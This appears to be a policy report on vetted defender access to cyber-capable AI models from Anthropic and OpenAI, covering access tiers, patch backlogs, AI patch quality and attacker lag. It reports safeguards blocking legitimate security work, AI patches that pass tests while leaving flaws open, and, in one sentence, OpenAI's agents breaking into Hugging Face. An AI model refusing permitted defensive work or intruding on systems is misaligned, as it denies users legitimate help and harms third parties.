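|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more in June | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Anthropic selects members, who must meet its security requirements | Not specified in the June announcement | Members get a model that Anthropic withheld from the public |
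| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, maintainers, individual researchers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Anthropic keeps usage data, and people review automated warnings; some organisations have exemptions | Blocks on malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
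| Same programme: Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them, up to 75 users | Same | Same, plus proof of past work and staff background checks | Same | Also blocks on authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Same programme: Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | Same | In-depth review with the US government | Same | Also blocks on attacking critical systems with permission |
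| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, as Sabin reported it | Companies that already protect essential services | Anthropic's frontier models, with engineers on site | Not specified at launch | Not specified at launch | Not specified at launch |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Security professionals; the most permissive models by invitation | GPT-5.3-Codex, then also GPT-5.4-Cyber | Access depends on identity and trust | Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity | Some blocks on high-risk security work |
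| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI verifies users | Can include logging and human oversight for service partners | External filters |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations approved for more sensitive work | Also further-trained models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI verifies users | Same as Blue | External filters and most trained refusals |

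At every access tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose. Cycode, a security company in the Cyber Verification Program, distinguishes these uses from work with a clear defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw, which Anthropic will permit for vetted users.

Anthropic's newer programme assigns tiers mainly by the work an applicant does. Running an essential service counts for less than it did under Glasswing, and doesn't by itself qualify anyone for the top tier. A power company that wants to watch its network for intruders belongs in Defense Access, while the company it hires to attack that network might need Specialized Access. This makes sense, because the power company would have little use for a tool that writes exploits and would have to guard it.

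An honest security team can still fail the review. One reason for refusal in an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is the risk that someone could force an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By contrast, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes defence and law-enforcement bodies among the company's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

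### One model under two names

In June, Anthropic was still refusing to release Mythos-class models to the general public. CyberScoop reported that the company said it lacked safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse and knew of no other developer that had them.

Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a restricted group of users. It did the same with the next version. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, an applicant's account of applying for access, describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 except for more permissive safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

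A vetted defender gets the same model as the public, with fewer restrictions. Ordinary users can still use it to review their code or help patch a known flaw. The arrangement would be easy to maintain during a training halt, because Anthropic could approve new defenders without changing the model's weights. OpenAI could do the same with both tiers of Daybreak.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep an attacker with a Fable account from using Mythos's capabilities. The safeguards can also hinder defenders. Anthropic warns approved users that the model or its filters may still block work that their tier permits.

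### A security firm, a volunteer and a water utility

Some firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. To join Anthropic's programme, an administrator at such a firm applies for the whole firm, proves their own identity and supplies the firm's registration number. For Red Team Access, the firm must attest that it checks its staff's backgrounds, controls their devices and uses a login method that resists phishing. It must also show that it does this kind of work. An established firm can show a professional accreditation or recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

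Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits. If it is approved for a higher tier, it can have up to 75 users, including every administrator. If it exceeds that limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

At this point the firm may use the model only on its own code and systems. To use it for clients, the firm has to apply again, which takes about another week. Under the "managed service" rules, the firm's staff run the model and check the results. Clients receive only the finished work and may not give the model instructions or see its raw output. The firm can also apply to sell a defensive product built on the model if customers cannot direct it. Anthropic does not yet accept products with a chat window, for example.

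OpenAI has a similar rule for the consultancies and security vendors in its partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), a partner's access to the model doesn't pass to its clients. In both cases, clients get roughly what adversarial testing as a service would give them, except that a private vendor runs the model instead of the model's owner.

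The process can be less demanding for firms that don't specialise in attacks. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated parts, says that Anthropic reviewed the uses Elisity declared and relaxed the restrictions on them. In an e-mail to the company Fintable, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic likewise says it has adjusted the safeguards to permit the work described in the application.

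The application is simpler for a volunteer who maintains a file-compression library. The volunteer needs a paid account, a photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real. Developing a full exploit may require Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Most maintainers will not need that, because a file that crashes the library is usually enough to write and test a patch.

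Money and time are harder to find. Using Mythos on Anthropic's Pro plan, for instance, costs extra credits. Funds for open-source security tend to go to organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, starting with a few large grants. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits earlier in the year, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients. Volunteers can also apply through OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying doesn't guarantee money or access to a model.

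Open-source volunteers can also get findings from a strong model without applying for access to it, so they have no restricted account to protect. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service, periodically checks participating projects and sends reports with suggested fixes. However, Sabin notes that nobody checks the reports before Anthropic sends them, so volunteers have to work out which findings are wrong.

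A water utility with one person looking after all its computers would normally apply for Defense Access. It must use a second login step and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that let its software call the model. In December, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys and require a login step that resists phishing. A bank's security team might do all this in an afternoon, but the utility's one employee has to fit it around all their other work. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes organisations that run essential services as having long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence.

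A model that searches source code may also be of limited use to the utility. Ee and colleagues reviewed five cases of attacks on essential services between 2015 and 2021. Poor settings played a part in all five, and three involved no major software flaw. At Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, a remote connection had no second login step. At water systems in Israel, attackers found remote controls that were exposed to the internet and poorly protected. A utility with similar problems needs someone to check and correct its settings before it needs a search for unknown flaws.

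Defense Access and Daybreak Blue can both help with such checks, if someone has time to run them. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It says teams used this support to review code and settings, then develop and confirm fixes, without interrupting the water supply. This is promising, but it is OpenAI's own account, and the company does not say how many utilities took part.

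The utility may do better to rely on a company that already looks after its equipment, as in Anthropic's new infrastructure programme. The programme's founding partners include the industrial-security company Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, and Anthropic will send engineers to help. Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and Sabin adds that it is unclear how partners will install fixes without disrupting the service.

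### How wide the circle should be

The best argument for limiting access to a small group is that a few organisations maintain the software everyone else uses. If Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of people can be safer without applying for access themselves. An AI developer can also vet 50 partners more closely than it could thousands, and there are fewer accounts to steal. Starting with a small group was reasonable in April, when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards for a public release.

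But a small circle leaves out most defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of them. Big software companies cannot correct a local hospital's settings or search for flaws in software that its suppliers wrote only for it. Ee and Kraprayoon add that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model they can't use.

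OpenAI has argued that defenders should have wide access, subject to verification and increasing with trust, because many kinds of defender protect the systems people rely on. Under this approach, the developer does not have to guess in advance which organisations matter, and someone with an unusual but honest need can apply.

Critics usually reply that a verified person can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, and that every new member adds to that risk. Wide programmes also have to relax some of their standards. Since September, OpenAI's policy has been to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). The announcement sets no minimum security standard, which Ee and colleagues would require before giving anyone advanced access. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that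 identity checks may also drive some users to other providers.

Others favour open release, which has a long tradition among security researchers. Ross Anderson, who wrote a standard textbook on security engineering, argued in 2008 that openness improves security in the long run. Independent researchers can contribute without belonging to an approved organisation, and more people can check one another's work. The argument is stronger if attackers will soon have the same abilities anyway. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If that happens, restrictions on Mythos will mainly hinder honest users.

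Eight months still gives defenders useful time to fix software, and a developer cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them. Ee and colleagues would consider open release for low-risk capabilities, or when open models are already as good, in which case restricting access would protect little.

A halt would strengthen the case for wide access with verification over the alternatives. While training continues, defenders without access can hope for a public model of similar ability within months. If everyone observed a halt, that model might not arrive until the halt ended, so excluding a hospital that needs access would do more harm. Open-weight models would also stop catching up, so there would be more to gain from keeping the strongest weights closed. The case for wide access depends on the developer reviewing applications quickly, however, and Anthropic already has a backlog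 for Red Team Access. A halt would probably bring it many more applicants.

In practice, Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become more similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals, while OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for selected organisations. They still differ over how many organisations, and which ones, should have tools for writing exploits.

### Excluded defenders and the help they were offered

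Even OpenAI's broader programme began with wealthy members. In April, it named 17 organisations that had joined Trusted Access for Cyber. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and the other nine sold technology or security services. None was a hospital or utility. The first Glasswing partners were also mostly large American firms. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this leaves out hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run critical systems but struggle to hire security staff. Security vendors have little reason to build products for them because the market is small and fragmented.

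Other defenders had access to the public models but found that safeguards hindered their work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a security practitioner's complaint from April about new restrictions that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. The author ran into them while using Anthropic's coding agent to look for patterns in git, a system that records changes to code. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". He was welcoming his own company's admission to Anthropic's programme, so he had something to promote, but OpenAI also acknowledged in February that restrictions on its own models had created friction for people working in good faith.

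The most serious case came in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Alex Goller, of the security firm Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it can do so only for teams vetted beforehand, because even a two-day review is too slow once an attacker is inside the network. If a halt included defender-first access, hospitals and utilities would need approval before an emergency.

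Developers have tried to reach more defenders through companies that already serve them. OpenAI's partners include the consultancies Accenture and PwC and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. By September, partners were offering more than 35 products and services that used Daybreak models. Anthropic has also put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its own code-scanning product, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. A hospital can use such tools without learning to run a restricted model, but it still has to pay for them.

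Access has also spread beyond the United States. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI has since given its cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. It also supplies NATO's communications agency, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. These agencies are good early recipients because they have trained staff and can pass on what they find, though hospitals and utilities in their countries may still need separate help.

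The largest offer to American defenders came on September 3, when OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. It gives priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides shared cyber defences to thousands of public bodies, will train a first group of defenders from the public sector and water systems and help them check findings and arrange fixes. Anthropic had made a smaller offer to US states in June. Hoodline (2026) put it at $15 million and reported that California and Texas were among the first to take part.

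The $1 billion consists of credits, access and training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the credits are for OpenAI's own products. A utility cannot use this support to hire a second technician or replace an old controller. OpenAI aims for defenders to use all of it within six months, by about March 2027. Its half-price offer to US government bodies lasts until the end of 2028, but a private utility or volunteer maintainer facing a long halt would need another source of money much sooner.

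## From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

A computer stays exposed to a known flaw until someone installs the fix. Models such as Mythos Preview have made flaws much easier to find, but people still do most of the work that follows, and many of them are volunteers or overstretched technicians. The protection that defender-first access brings depends on how fast these people can work.

### The stages of a repair

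In the earlier example, a program unpacks compressed files without checking how much space they need. A model reads the source code and reports a possible flaw. At this point the report is only a candidate finding, because the model may have missed a check elsewhere in the program.

A security engineer has to confirm the flaw. The engineer builds the program and checks whether opening the crafted file crashes it. A crash alone doesn't prove a security problem, so the engineer also works out whether an attacker could get such a file to the program and what damage would follow, then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw. The security company Trail of Bits, which runs a repair programme for open-source software with OpenAI, found that models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them guidance. According to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the best remedy is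 for each project to write down what it counts as an attack and point AI tools to that document.

Reports of software flaws can become published security advisories without anyone confirming them. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes an analysis by the software company JFrog of six published advisories about SQLite, a widely used database. JFrog believes that a language model wrote them. One advisory described a patch that had never existed. The Linux company Red Hat gave another the maximum severity score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6. JFrog concluded that no step in the public reporting system requires anyone to reproduce a flaw.

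After confirming a flaw, the finder reports it privately to the maintainer. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This schedule puts some pressure on the maintainer and gives users time to update.

The maintainer then writes a patch or reviews someone else's. Adding a length check may take minutes, but the maintainer must also make sure that valid files still open, look for the same mistake elsewhere and add a test. Users get the fix only when the project releases a new version, as the Brotli case showed. Many organisations run older versions, and someone has to adapt the fix to each of these, a task called backporting. Trail of Bits says it uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to cut this work from days to hours per fix. Finally, the operator of each affected system has to test and install the update.

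Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, set out what this costs. Leaving out the extra work of proving that a flaw is exploitable, and the installation itself, their formula for the cost of one accepted fix simplifies to

S/(N × p) + c/p + w + m

where S is the cost of the whole search, N is the number of candidate reports and p is the share of them that are genuine flaws. The other letters are labour costs: c for checking one report, w for preparing one patch with its tests, and m for the maintainer's work of reviewing and releasing it. Cheaper models reduce S, and more accurate ones raise p. Neither change reduces w or m, so as models improve, those two terms make up more and more of the bill.

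Accuracy has already improved a good deal. When Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, it submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so reviewers read about five reports for each accepted vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each takes half an hour to two hours of expert time. If 90% of reports were genuine, reviewers would read little more than one per flaw. In open-source projects, maintainers do much of this work unpaid on nights and weekends.

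### Anthropic's open-source findings in May 2026

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It counted far fewer finished patches than the model's first estimate of the number of flaws.

| What Anthropic counted | Number | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Candidates rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
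| High or critical candidates assessed | 1,752 | Six security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic |
| Valid flaws among those assessed | 1,587 (90.6%) | Same |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | Same |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or security firms where possible, otherwise Claude |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | Public advisories and Anthropic's own scans |

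Anthropic gives three reasons why the last figure is low. Most of the reports were still well inside the 90-day period, so it expected many more patches soon. It was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to look for the change itself. The third reason is a real shortage of labour. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches.

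The figures in the table do not all describe the same group of flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 14%. Dividing 75 by all 6,202 candidates gives a repair rate of about 1%, but maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates, and some will turn out to be false. Some reported flaws also skipped the earlier stages. At maintainers' request, Anthropic sent them 1,129 findings of all severities without assessing them first, and Claude rated 175 of these as high or critical. The 530 reported flaws and the 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that Anthropic had yet to report add up to 1,357, which is more than the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical.

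Those 827 flaws are a backlog on Anthropic's side, delayed before any maintainer could start work. The delay was partly deliberate, since Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for each flaw, but it means volunteer maintainers weren't the only bottleneck.

Anthropic also says that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average is probably too low, because it leaves out the slowest repairs, which maintainers had not yet finished.

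The same post shows how much faster repair can be when the finder owns the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Claude Security. Anthropic credits the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, with no outside volunteer to persuade. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, since the post doesn't give their severity. By then, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, but Anthropic published no total for those fixed.

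### Patch the Planet and the European review

By August 20, the 90 days had run out for every flaw Anthropic had found by its May count, so Anthropic's most hopeful explanation applies only to the early months. Later figures from Patch the Planet, a programme Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, suggest that the labour shortage lasted longer.

Patch the Planet tries to supply the missing labour. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, searching the code with OpenAI's models, discarding false alarms and writing patches. The maintainers decide what to accept. In the first week, the engineers covered 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, and maintainers accepted 37. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes themselves within hours.

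Few projects could keep up that pace. On October 25, Exame (2026) reported 1,995 findings in 68 projects on the programme's public dashboard. After about five months of work by a company that specialises in this, the engineers and maintainers had written patches for about a third of the findings (679), and maintainers had accepted patches for just under a quarter (466).

In early November, the programme's public page, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, listed 2,055 findings in 72 projects. Since October 25, the total had risen by 60 and maintainers had accepted six more patches, but the number of patches written was still 679. The page listed the other 1,376 findings as awaiting a patch.

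This gap overstates the amount of dangerous unfinished work. The more detailed dashboard, Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, counts every report, including those that reviewers closed while sorting them, so some of the 1,376 may never need a patch. Many of the findings on it have only a medium or low rating. A week or two without new patches may mean only that the engineers were busy with other work, or that nobody had updated the count. These explanations probably don't account for the whole gap, because it is so large. One maintainer praised the findings and added, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

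European agencies had better results on a smaller scale. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, published a review of 27 software projects they had searched for flaws with several frontier models. OpenAI, whose models were among those used, says that maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible issues and confirmed 95%, or about 84, as genuine. This supports the view that confirmation is getting easier. These figures don't show how many issues maintainers had not yet assessed, or how many of the 84 they had fixed.

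In an earlier search of software used by EU institutions, ENISA found four flaws and got all of them fixed. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking security flaws. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the program did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker could reuse it to reset the password and take over the account. Getting access to OpenAI's models had taken months of negotiation.

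CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. But everyone running an affected router still had to install the update.

### Whether the patches work

Models could remove much of the backlog if they could write patches that maintainers trusted. They can already write patches quickly, but the quality is uneven, and a bad patch can be worse than none because it leads people to think the problem is solved.

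Researchers at Northwestern University tested how well AI agents could fix 112 real security flaws from 84 open-source projects. Many earlier tests checked only whether the input that triggered the flaw still crashed the program, but the researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. Fixes from the newest model they tried stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026).

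One of the flaws was in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The maintainers corrected the faulty logic. A typical AI patch instead made PHP return an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke requests that PHP was supposed to handle. Both versions passed PHP's existing tests. Gatti, who built a separate benchmark called CVE-Bench, repeatedly saw agents edit the right file and pass every existing test but leave the same flaw open in a neighbouring branch of the code.

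*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password company 1Password, reports a much lower success rate. Only 26% of AI patches removed the flaw without causing a new security problem or an unwanted change in the software. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, about half left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and a fifth fixed it but changed how the software behaved. Nearly 5% opened a new security hole, whether or not they closed the old one.

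Trail of Bits says that this benchmark misrepresents AI patching. There are good reasons not to generalize from the 26% figure. The researchers generated 6,080 patches for only six flaws, and they gave the models misleading guidance in some tests. The success rate was 65% with correct guidance, close to the Northwestern result, and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. The study is most useful as a warning that a model will probably write a bad patch if the engineer who confirms the flaw misunderstands it.

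The figures from Patch the Planet cover patches that people had already reviewed. In a study published on October 21, Trail of Bits checked more than 130 merged changes for regressions (things a change breaks) and found 21, roughly one for every six changes. Sixteen affected how the software worked, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. The company says none broke a security protection. It was checking its own work, but it had little reason to invent failures, and the result is plausible for patches that both an engineer and a maintainer had read. Maintainers still have the extra work of fixing these regressions.

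Maintainers also reject patches that work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The maintainers would not merge many of the changes that had passed the automated tests. The tasks were general programming, so security fixes might fare differently. They also approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so some of the rejections reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

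Fixes may also be getting less reliable across open-source software. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* reports that the share of GitHub fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3% during 2026. Terra Security, which counted them, does not blame AI directly. Rushed or AI-written patches could explain the rise, but so could closer inspection, since a patch shows attackers and researchers where to look. Terra found that patches for flaws already under attack were four times as likely to prove broken as other patches from the same vendors, and it thinks the extra attention is probably why.

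### Organisations that install fixes slowly

Organisations can take months to install even a perfect patch. In an ENISA survey of European companies that manage computer systems for other organisations, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). One slow provider can leave all of its many customers exposed. Attackers often need only days, and sometimes only minutes, to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack.

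Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations like these "trailing-edge". They run old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to apply updates quickly. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some had reason to accept the risk. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, and a small company could reasonably expect them to choose a richer target. It also rarely had to pay for the harm that a breach caused its customers. Murphy and Stone argue that AI increases this risk by lowering the cost of each attack, but they expect many companies to spend more on security only after an attacker has done serious damage.

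Access to a better model would not change those incentives. A provider that takes three months to install a patch from Microsoft would take just as long if Mythos had found the flaw. A model could help by listing the machines that run an old version or by testing an update on a copy of the system, but someone still has to approve the change and deal with anything that breaks.

Automatic installation would save more time. ENISA expects some operators of essential services may have to adopt it because their approval procedures are too slow. But an automatic update can shut down the service it was meant to protect. The Trail of Bits study found roughly one regression for every six changes, so a hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it on the system that holds patient records.

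Industrial equipment is harder to update. A controller in a chemical plant or waterworks may run day and night for years, and restarting it can stop the process it controls. A model can find a flaw in the controller in hours, but the operator usually has to wait for planned maintenance to install the fix, and that may be the next annual shutdown. The equipment maker may also need to test the patch with that setup first. Some old devices never get a patch because the maker no longer supports them.

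Attackers have reached equipment of this kind. In October and November 2026, cyberattacks hit supermarket refrigeration systems in at least nine European countries, according to Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026). It is unclear whether earlier patching would have prevented them, because attackers can also get in through stolen passwords or insecure settings.

An operator that cannot install a fix can sometimes protect the system by disconnecting a controller from the internet, allowing only certain computers to reach it, or turning off the faulty feature. Infobae reports that several EU governments took websites offline to keep attackers from exploiting a flaw in PHP. Such measures let defenders act on a finding before a patch exists, but some equipment, such as a water pump, cannot stay offline as long as a government website can.

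### When the backlog grows

A backlog grows when confirmed flaws arrive faster than people fix them. If a project starts with B unfixed flaws, receives new ones at a rate of a per month and fixes f per month, the backlog after t months is B + (a − f) × t. The project clears the backlog in B/(f − a) months if f is greater than a, and never clears it otherwise.

The slowest stage limits how many fixes a company can install. If it can confirm 50 flaws a month, patch 20 and install ten fixes, it will end up with ten installed fixes a month. Finding flaws faster would only lengthen the queue, and so would patching them faster if installation stayed the same. The claim that access to a strong model adds little protection without more capacity for repair is based on this limit.

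For a volunteer project, more findings can even do harm. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives 100 confirmed reports on the same day. If the finder keeps to the usual 90-day deadline, the project will have fixed 30 flaws by then, and the other 70 will become public without a patch. The finder can avoid this by extending the deadline or sending reports more slowly, but then the flaws remain unfixed for longer.

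The claim is too strong for other defenders. A project that can fix ten flaws a month is better off choosing the ten most dangerous from a list of 100 than fixing the only ten it knows about. Operators of the systems in the refrigeration and PHP cases can also sometimes restrict access before a patch exists. And the model can do some of the repair work. The businesses that patched 2,100 flaws with Claude Security had access to the code, staff who could approve changes and a model that could draft them.

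Access probably helps a large software company a lot from the first month. It helps a volunteer project much less unless somebody also pays for review and maintenance, and it may do almost nothing for a utility that cannot install the fixes it already has. Pesoli and colleagues want the organisations that depend on open-source software to pay for more of this work. They would also judge a search by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, which is a better measure of whether access is helping than the number of flaws found.

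A training halt would affect both sides of the backlog rule. Repeated scans with the same model find fewer new flaws, so a halt should lower *a* and could plausibly let maintainers catch up in the long run.

At first, however, defender-first access would raise *a*, because more defenders would use strong models to search software that nobody had searched so thoroughly before. Patch the Planet gained 60 findings in about 11 days, or more than 160 a month, while it had averaged about 136 new patches a month since early June. The programme also added four projects in those 11 days, so the findings might have slowed if it had stopped taking new ones. But wider access during a halt would bring in new projects too.

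If Patch the Planet stopped searching for flaws and kept writing patches at its average pace, it would need about ten months to write one for every finding still waiting. Maintainers would need about 17 months to accept them all at the average pace of acceptance. These estimates are rough, because some findings need no patch and the easiest repairs may already be done. Still, the estimates suggest that a halt would have to last much longer than OpenAI's pauses of 2026 to visibly reduce a backlog of this size.

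Slow installation further lengthens the time needed. If a flaw is reported on the first day of a halt, the maintainer patches it two weeks later (Anthropic's average), and a service provider takes another three months to install the fix, the flaw would remain open on that provider's systems for about 15 weeks.

A halt would also stop models from getting better at writing patches. In the Northwestern study, the newest of three generations of Claude models did best, an improvement maintainers would not have had under a halt. Maintainers could offset part of this loss by writing instructions that tell agents how to build and test the software, which they could keep doing throughout a halt. When the researchers gave agents such instructions, the same model's success rate on flaws in C and C++ rose by 20 percentage points.

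Repair may also catch up without a halt. In November, Linus Torvalds said that fixes to the Linux kernel were coming in faster than new reports, even though AI developers were still releasing stronger models. Unlike most open-source projects, though, Linux has many paid programmers. For a library maintained by one volunteer, a year without new models would help only if the volunteer, or someone paid to help, had time to make the fixes.

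## How long defenders stay ahead, with and without a halt

A repair protects people only if it reaches their computers before attackers can use the flaw it fixes. The time available is the head start, H, the date attackers get a capability minus the date defenders got it. Suppose a software company received Mythos Preview in April 2026 and criminals could download an equally capable model that November. The company would have a head start of seven months. A hospital that gained access in October would have one month. If a hostile state had trained a similar model in March, the company and the hospital would have a negative head start against that state but would still be ahead of the criminals.

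The same model can therefore give many different head starts, depending on the defender, the attacker and the skill in question.

### Adaptation buffers

The idea of using such a delay to prepare is older than the access programmes. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that as more developers become able to build AI systems, it gets harder to control which systems exist and how they spread. They called for more work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner added a deadline for such preparation, set by the gap between the strongest models and the widely available ones. She called this gap an "adaptation buffer", apparently the first use of the term. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* also presents the concept as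 hers.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She objected that the cost of matching any fixed level of performance keeps falling, even as the best models cost more to train. Someone who wants to break into a power grid needs only a fixed level of skill, so they don't have to keep up with the best model. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. To block access permanently, governments would have to monitor a growing number of people as the computers needed got smaller. She would accept a temporary delay and use it to improve defences.

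Toner's adaptation buffer starts once people can clearly foresee a capability, which can be before any defender has access to it. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer but leaves H unchanged. Defenders can use this time even without a model, as when a water company learns what attacks to expect and plans how to restore service after one. A training halt would lengthen the buffer for capabilities that no model has yet, which would help even a utility that never gets vetted access.

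Ee and Kraprayoon consider the delay a drawback because they expect it to hold back useful products too. They also warn against wasting it, and compare this danger to what happened in China during Covid-19. Strict controls let people travel freely inside the country for about two years, but few of the most vulnerable old people got vaccinated, and many died when the controls ended. Defenders could face a similar shock if a halt ended before they finished their repairs.

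### How far behind attackers are

Most published estimates measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* adds a newer figure from a separate index of cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from AISI's own tests, and The Decoder reports a similar comparison by Lyptus Research. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers China.

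| Who is catching up | Skill compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers (Epoch AI, May 2026) | General ability | About 4 months |
| Open-weight developers (Epoch AI, October 2026) | Cyber skills, mostly building exploits | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight developers (AISI, July 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| Open-weight developers (AISI, July 2026) | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
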